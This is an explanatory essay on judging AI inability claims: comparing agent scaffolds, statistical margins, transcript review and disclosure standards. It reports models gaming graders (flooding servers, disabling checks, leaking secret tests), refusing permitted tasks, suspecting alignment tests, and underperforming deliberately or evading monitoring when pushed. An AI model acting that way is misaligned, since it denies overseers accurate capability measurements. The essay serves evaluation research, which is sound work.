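The 95% interval is *d* ± 1.96 × SE, which runs from −2.2 to 14.2 points. If the evaluator treated the paired scores as coming from two separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 7.0 points and the interval would run from −7.7 to 19.7.

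The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a shortfall of 14 points. The evaluator's scaffold therefore meets the standard if the margin is 15 points. If the margin is 10 points, the scaffold has not met the standard, although it hasn't clearly failed either.

An evaluator who only has to avoid a significant difference does best with a small test, because almost no difference is significant with ten tasks, but one who has to bring the whole interval below the margin needs a large test. If the scaffolds were equally good but had different outcomes on 18% of tasks, the evaluator would need about 140 tasks for an 80% chance of meeting a 10-point margin, and about 560 for a 5-point margin. A 40-task benchmark like Cybench is too small for either margin, because the interval would reach 13 points even if the two scores were equal.

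Running each task several times helps, because some of the disagreement between scaffolds is luck. METR has found that results can vary a lot between runs with the same agent and prompt. If the reference scaffold's results differ on 15 of the 100 tasks from one run to the next, luck could account for most of the 18 differences in the table. With several runs, the evaluator can calculate each task's success rate in each scaffold, and then calculate the interval from the differences between those rates. Extra runs can't make up for having too few tasks, however, because the scaffolds might differ on kinds of task that the sample misses.

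To claim that a model scores below a danger threshold, an evaluator following METR's protocol must repeat all the tasks until the 95% interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. The evaluator has to correct for stopping early, because checking the interval after every round and stopping at the first good result gives several chances for a lucky result. The same correction applies to a margin.

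Together, the two runs in the table solved 52 of the tasks. If the model's successes on the 12 tasks it solved only in the reference scaffold were genuine, the evaluator can't say it is unable to do those tasks, whatever the margin. As with the pooled results on CyberGym, some of the rise from 46 to 52 may only reflect the extra try.

### Picking the best of many scaffolds

An evaluator who follows METR's advice to use the highest-performing version may try ten scaffolds. If the evaluator picks the best one by its score on the test tasks, that score will be too high.

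Imagine ten equally good scaffolds, in each of which the model has a 40% chance of solving any task. On 100 tasks, a scaffold's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the best of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean:

40 + 1.54 × 4.9 ≈ 47.5

So the winner would appear to beat a reference scaffold with a true score of 46, even though its own true score is six points lower. The inflation is smaller if the model reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others, because its score then varies less by chance.

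An inflated score can undermine an inability claim, even though it makes the model look more capable. It can lead the evaluator to conclude that its scaffold has met the standard and then use that scaffold on other tasks, where the luck doesn't carry over. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the winner on development tasks and run only that scaffold on the held-out ones, or run the winner again on new tasks.

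In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives an extreme case of this inflation. It calculated the time horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent whose score on each task matched that of the best real agent on that task. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the figure only to check that its tasks could still measure longer time horizons. It warned that the method picks the luckiest agent on each task after the fact and may include runs that cheated. It also doubted that anyone could build an agent that came close to the composite's performance with one attempt per task.

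The 52 tasks in the paired example come from the same kind of pooling. The total is an accurate count of tasks the model has done at least once, but it overestimates what a combined scaffold would score on new tasks with one attempt each.

### What the UK institute found in 6,390 transcripts

Comparing scores from two scaffolds can't reveal a fault that both share, so someone also has to read the transcripts of the runs. If a model refuses a third of the tasks in each scaffold, for example, the scores may match perfectly and both be far too low.

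The UK AI Security Institute did this for a set of its own hacking tests. Nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The models ran in a ReAct scaffold with a command line, Python, two tools for analysing programs and one for submitting the flag. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

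The researchers began by reading failed attempts at ten tasks and noting anything that suggested a bug or under-elicitation. They then used simple programs to search the transcripts for those problems, and had a language model label the messages in a smaller sample. The institute calls the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with higher numbers for newer models.

| Fault | Models | How often |
|---|---|---|
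| A standard refusal phrase | B4 | 30% of transcripts |
| A standard refusal phrase | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| A warning that the request broke the developer's usage policy | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| A message that didn't use any tool | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of the model's messages |
| Declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do | B1, B2, B3 | 20–60% of messages, in a sample of unsolved tasks |

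The researchers noticed B4's refusals when they first read the transcripts, and the transcripts' lengths then showed how common the refusals were. About 30% of B4's attempts ran to some 800 messages, and nearly all of the model's messages in those attempts were versions of the same apology. B4 typically entered the apology in the flag-submission tool, which the scaffold let it use without limit. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks the model hadn't attempted.

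If B4 refused at random, ten attempts per task would undo much of this damage, because B4 would go ahead with some of them. Repeated attempts don't help with a task that B4 always refuses, and the transcripts suggest that its refusals may have been concentrated on certain tasks. The institute plotted one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of them B4 hardly used the command line or Python.

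Another fault would not have shown up in the scores. The institute had set every reasoning model to high effort, but developer A's models hardly used their reasoning mode. The study doesn't establish why. An evaluator that relied only on its settings would have wrongly reported that it tested these models at high reasoning effort.

The institute presents the study as preliminary. It checked for some faults in only part of the transcripts, and it didn't test which faults a different prompt or scaffold would fix. The rates therefore measure how often something went wrong, not how many more tasks the models could have solved. The newest models, A4 and B5, showed almost none of the giving-up behavior in the labelled sample, though B5's policy warnings show that newer models can have their own problems.

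Reading only the failures creates a bias too. When METR reviewed failed runs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because nobody had also looked for lucky or undeserved successes. The correction raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so it didn't affect the comparison between the two models, but it would matter for a claim that either model falls below a fixed threshold.

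### Cheating, which pushes scores up

Undeserved successes also distort comparisons of scaffolds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a tool that uses a language model to search its old test logs for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. It divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model obtains the answer, and grader gaming, where the model passes the scoring program without doing the task.

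| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searching the internet for flags and published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code, in which someone had fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | Crashing the server with a flood of data instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

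In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this. CAISI's staff confirmed by hand each successful cheat the tool reported, but the tool may have missed others. CAISI says attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model in its Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none of the guesses was right.

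Whether a trick counts as cheating depends on the claim being tested. Flooding a server isn't evidence that a model can exploit a software flaw, but it may be enough for a criminal who only wants the server offline. Copying a flag from a website never helps against a real target, because nobody has published the answer.

Even rates this low can change the result of a scaffold comparison, which can depend on a handful of tasks. Suppose the evaluator checks the logs from the paired example and finds that the model cheated on four of the 12 tasks it solved only in the reference scaffold, perhaps because that scaffold had web access. If those four are counted as failures, the difference falls to 2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 9.3, and the evaluator's scaffold now meets a 10-point margin. If the four cheats were instead among the six tasks solved only in the evaluator's scaffold, the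 difference grows to 10 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 17.1, and the evaluator's scaffold is significantly worse. Because four runs out of 200 can change the conclusion, the evaluator has to search the logs of both scaffolds with the same tool and the same rules.

The scaffold can also influence how much a model cheats. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Sol had, for example, hidden code in its intermediate submissions that revealed how a task's secret tests worked. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often this happens. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in question:

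| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model exploits a loophole as failures, but it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting these runs as failures is especially risky for an inability claim, because a model that takes a shortcut hasn't shown that it would have failed without one. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR's 2024 guidelines restrict such reruns to cases where the code has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become much easier, so that evaluators can't explain away successes they don't like.

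### More tokens, and a second team

Giving scaffolds the same budget is hard because they use tokens differently. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI interface it used couldn't return several alternative replies to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had set up to then. It is usually fairer to set equal limits in dollars than in tokens.

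METR then checked whether performance had plateaued. Raising the token budget beyond 5 million brought only a modest improvement, so an even larger budget was unlikely to change the result much. Some other models' curves rose at the very end because the scaffold reminds models to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens. An evaluator could mistake that rise for a sign that the model needed more tokens.

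A plateau applies only to the scaffold and tasks tested. A scaffold without compaction stops benefiting from more tokens once the context window is full, even if the model could use ten times as many in a better scaffold. In tests on simulated networks, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. METR's protocol sets a minimum budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For a task that takes a specialist eight hours at $100 an hour, that is $1,600 per attempt, while many published hacking tests stopped at a few dollars.

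The last step is to have another team try to improve the score significantly, which METR recommends as a check on the evaluators' declaration. People who have tuned a scaffold for weeks stop noticing its faults. Nobody had planned such a check for CORE-Bench, but an outsider's run with Claude Code showed that the benchmark's own scaffold was weak.

The second team needs the model, the development tasks and the first team's scaffold and logs, but not the held-out tasks. It should have roughly the same skill and time as the actor in the claim, and preferably a reward for success. The declaration was wrong if the team finds a large improvement. If it finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how hard it tried, and an afternoon's work by two engineers would add very little evidence.

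### METR's evaluations in 2026

METR still uses much of this procedure, though its recent conclusions rest less on any one test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version alongside the final one. After the trouble with cheating, METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That is reasonable when a test breaks down, but the conclusion then depends on OpenAI's own elicitation and on the trend continuing.

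In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with 10 business days of API access. One task was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called the evaluation preliminary and assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, not whether it met a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Ten business days is half of what the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, and it leaves little time to tune a scaffold, compare it with a reference and bring in a second team.

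METR has also worked on detecting problems that no scaffold can fix. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes better automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes that developers work with it to produce public evidence about their internal use of AI, including how much automation is speeding up their progress.

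Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This also makes scaffolds harder to compare. If a model solves 98 of 100 tasks in one scaffold and 97 in another, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about which scaffold would do better on the harder tasks that an inability claim is about. The evaluator needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and these are becoming expensive to make for the strongest models.

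## Reporting the scaffold and judging the claim

Most people who have to judge an inability claim never see the tests. They read a system card, in which a developer describes its safety testing of a model, or an outside evaluator's report. A careful comparison with a reference scaffold helps these readers only if the evaluator publishes it.

### What to look for in a report

A reviewer can check a report against this list:

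| The report should state | Without it, a reader can't tell |
|---|---|
| The claim, with the actor and the score that would count as dangerous | Whether any result could have refuted the claim |
| The exact model version, and which safeguards were on | Whether the tested model is the released one, and whether refusals lowered the score |
| The scaffold, with its version, settings and tools | Whether the model had memory, compaction or a debugger |
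| The budget per attempt, in tokens, time and money | Whether runs ended because the model was stuck or because it ran out |
| The number of attempts per task | Whether a rare success would have shown up |
| The reference standard | Whose scaffold the evaluator was trying to match |
| The shortfall against that standard, with its interval and the margin | Whether the evaluator matched it |
| Who read the failed runs, how many, and what they found | How many failures were spurious |
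| Scores at two or more budgets | Whether the score was still rising |

All of this fits in one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> On 200 held-out hacking tasks, the release version of the model, with its refusals removed, solved 36 at least once in ten attempts. It ran in Inspect's react() scaffold with compaction on, a debugger and up to $40 per attempt. The best public agent solved 40 of the same tasks under the same limits. The 95% interval for the shortfall is −1.9 to 5.9 percentage points, which is within the 10-point margin the evaluators had set beforehand. Two engineers read the logs of 60 failed tasks, fixed a time limit that had cut off some runs, and reran every affected task. Doubling the budget resulted in one more solved task. The developer would have considered the model dangerous in the hands of a small criminal group if it had solved 60 tasks.

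A paragraph like this gives a reviewer details to dispute, which a bare statement that the model "ran with custom scaffolding" does not. For example, the reviewer could object that the criminal group might fine-tune the model, and the evaluators don't mention trying that.

The reviewer should also note the date of the version they read. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed it on three later dates that month. One change corrected scores on a health benchmark that the company had run with the wrong configuration.

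### Four sets of disclosure rules

Four recent documents recommend what evaluators should disclose, and all are voluntary. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft called AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agent systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook ends with a list of details that OpenAI thinks standards for outside evaluators should require. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July 2026 on behalf of nine countries and the European Union.

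| Rules | Main scope | On the scaffold | On the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Describe the scaffold, tools and prompts | State what would rule the capability in or out |
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks of models and agents | Document the test's settings | Qualify the claims |
| OpenAI's list | Outside tests of frontier models | Describe the scaffold, tools and budget | State the type of claim and how closely the test reflects it |
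| International network | Automated tests, mostly without agents | Record every setting tried, and why the evaluator kept or dropped it | Out of scope |

STREAM sets a minimum and a "full credit" level for most items. To meet the minimum, an evaluator who used an open-source scaffold, such as Inspect's ReAct agent, only has to name it. That is too little for an inability claim, because the ReAct agent has compaction off by default and a reader needs to know whether the evaluator turned it on. For full credit, the evaluator must also give the limits on tokens or time and describe how the team designed the prompts. STREAM also asks for results under alternative conditions, which would show how much the score depends on the scaffold. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

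OpenAI's list suits agents better. It includes turns, tokens, retries, running time and cost, and the expected cost per success where that applies. Evaluators should also explain how they looked for cheating, refusals and similar problems, and how the confirmed cases changed the score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, for example, the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

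Neither STREAM's rules on elicitation nor OpenAI's list requires a comparison with a named reference scaffold. OpenAI comes closest by asking evaluators who claim strong elicitation to explain "why the setup is a credible proxy for the claimed capability". An evaluator could answer with a sentence of reassurance, but a measured shortfall against such a scaffold would be much harder to misrepresent.

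The NIST draft was open for comment until March 31, 2026, and the international network was still citing the draft in July. According to a group of Princeton researchers in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task as well as the overall score, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton group wants evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs.

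Results from repeated runs on each task matter a great deal for inability claims. Suppose two models each succeed in 20% of their runs. One solves the same fifth of the tasks every time, while the other has a 20% chance on every task. With ten independent attempts per task, the first still solves 20% of the tasks, but the second solves about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both have the same average score, so a reader needs the per-task results to see which model is more dangerous.

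The international network mostly doesn't cover agents. It refers readers to the NIST draft and METR's protocol, among others, for advice on designing scaffolds. Its rule about recording discarded settings is still useful for agents, because readers can then see how hard the evaluators worked and how many scaffolds they tried.

The network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but on a small benchmark this can leave too few tasks for the final test. On a 40-task benchmark like Cybench, it leaves 8 to 12. Even if the model failed all 12, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks usually matters more than the split. An evaluator with few tasks should keep a larger share for the final test or find new ones.

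### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported some of their methods. Its table lists only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These five may have done elicitation without reporting it. Some of the eight models, including Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came out before the Code.

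The three developers that reported their methods gave different amounts of detail. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had context resets and automatic summaries on CyberGym. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts on its hacking tests, which ranged from 10 to 50. OpenAI gave the number of attempts for GPT-5 and wrote that it had used scaffolds, special prompts and extra training where relevant, but it didn't say which tests used them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low GPT-5 score came from a test that did. The table also records only whether a developer mentioned a method, so a poor scaffold counts as much as a good one.

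*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked more closely at three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. But none gave full details of elicitation or stated what evidence would overturn its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

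All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the developers couldn't have followed it because it came out later. To limit bias, two of the researchers usually scored each test independently, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object before the scores were final.

One of their examples shows how a small difference in a test's format can change the conclusion. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which each question has one correct choice, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. In the harder version that the test's makers recommend, the model has to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

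Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety. For instance, OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking tasks, though its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what score would be sufficient.

Stein-Perlman also gives examples of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 with the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams' scores with Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores with the two models. Google DeepMind's score on another AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several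 attempts.

Anthropic had noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. That is plausible, but different time limits or scoring could also explain some of the gap. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how often.

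OpenAI has since adopted some of the same standards in its playbook. It now calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and wants evaluators to report how they elicited the result. However, it addresses this advice to outside evaluators and doesn't commit to following it in its own system cards.

A more recent review suggests that the problem persists. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify its results. It finds similar weaknesses in system cards from OpenAI and Google, but credits Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than either company did.

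Another critique, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to OpenAI's confidence about what Astra can't do. One example is steganography (here, hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text). OpenAI writes in the system card that it has "not seen evidence" of this, which is a modest statement about its tests. It then infers that Astra's ability to evade monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference is closer to a claim of inability, so it needs evidence that the tests would have revealed the skill if Astra had it.

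### An audit of GPT-5.5's rating

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 puts the model below the company's Critical threshold for hacking, partly because of failures in agent tests. The threshold gives the reviewer a fairly clear claim to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI does not quantify "many" or "hardened", so a borderline result would be open to argument.

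The better evidence comes from a test in which GPT-5.5 spent several days searching for flaws in browsers and other software, using OpenAI's private research scaffold, and did not complete an exploit. OpenAI built that scaffold for the kind of work the first condition describes, so the test meets a higher standard than one using the shipped agent. It is unclear whether the scaffold also matches what the strongest plausible attacker would use, because readers can't compare it with another.

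The simulated networks add little support, since GPT-5.5 failed only one of the 15 scenarios. If the 16 trials of that scenario were independent, its success rate was probably below 17%, but this estimate applies only to the scaffold OpenAI used. The card doesn't name that scaffold, so a reviewer should ask whether compaction was on before counting the failure as evidence of inability.

The model might also have held back. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. The result is reassuring about question-and-answer tests, but the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

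The card therefore supports only the conclusion that GPT-5.5, running in a specialised scaffold over several days, did not build a complete exploit for the software OpenAI chose. It doesn't show that a state with its own scaffold and private data would also have failed. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound.

The rating was probably right anyway. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, even with safeguards off. If Sol is at least as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 would probably have failed there too. This support is modest because Sol might have succeeded in another scaffold, but it comes from an evaluator that didn't build the model.

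### When the details are secret

OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the scaffold it used to search browsers for flaws, because criminals could use it too. Developers may also want to keep their methods from competitors, and published test questions can end up in a later model's training data.

OpenAI's list makes an exception for these cases. Its requirements apply "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and it suggests no substitute for the missing details. STREAM offers a better solution, in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in their review, giving credit for a withheld item if an outsider had vouched for it.

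The reader then has to judge the outside reviewers. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and what access they had to the model. A useful review statement would include who paid the reviewers, how long they had, and whether they ran the scaffold or only read a description of it. Without such details, a reader learns almost nothing from a statement like "We reviewed the methodology and found it rigorous."

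A developer can also give some evidence without revealing any code. It can run the private scaffold on a public benchmark and publish its score beside the best public agent's, using the same model and budget for both. If the private scaffold solves 40% of the tasks and the public one solves 60%, the private scaffold is clearly not good enough for that kind of task. If the private one scores higher, the reader has some reason to trust it elsewhere, though less if the developer tuned it on that benchmark.

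Keeping a scaffold secret weakens the public case for a claim, even when the secrecy is justified. A reviewer who can't see the scaffold, and has neither a detailed statement about it nor a public comparison, should accept only a conclusion about what happened in the developer's own test.

### How far the conclusion can go

The same failures can support conclusions of very different strength. Each conclusion in this table requires the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

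| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model failed these tasks in this scaffold. | The model version, scaffold settings, budget, attempts and results for each task |
| The model failed mainly because of its own limits in this scaffold. | A review of the failed runs, reruns after repairs, and checks for refusals and deliberate underperformance |
| The model would do little better in the reference scaffold. | A comparison on held-out tasks, with the whole interval inside a margin fixed in advance, and scores that level off as the budget rises |
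| This class of actor can't do the harm with the model today. | A description of the actor, a setup at least as good as theirs, tasks no harder than the real one, and a success rate too low for the actor's budget |
| This class of actor cannot make the model do it before a stated date. | A margin for better scaffolds and training, plus a plan to retest and restrict the model or, if the weights are public, a defensible forecast |

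The second conclusion is already hard to support for some models. The UK AI Security Institute's model B4 produced a standard refusal in 30% of its transcripts, so many of its failures support only the first. OpenAI reports that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. That result gives no sign that Astra does this unprompted, but an evaluator can't rule out deliberate underperformance in a model like this just by reading its reasoning. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps would be a stronger check.

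For the fourth conclusion, the evaluator has to include whatever the actor could add to the model, which may mean fine-tuning, specialist tools, or a person with the right skills working alongside it. An evaluator who leaves one of these out should narrow the claim, for instance to actors who can't fine-tune the model.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, and that current methods can't overcome this. Their argument casts doubt on the last two conclusions. It rules out the claim that nobody could ever make the model do the task, so the table omits that claim. A claim about one class of actor also depends on facts about those actors, such as their budget and whether the evaluator's team is more skilled than they are. Evidence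 about those facts can make the claim reasonable without proving it. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and a developer who relies on either of the last two conclusions should say how confident it is and why.

Sometimes the evidence supports neither ability nor inability. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra. That wording is accurate when the tests are inconclusive, and the safe response is to protect the model as if it had the capability. OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold by the time it released the model on September 3.
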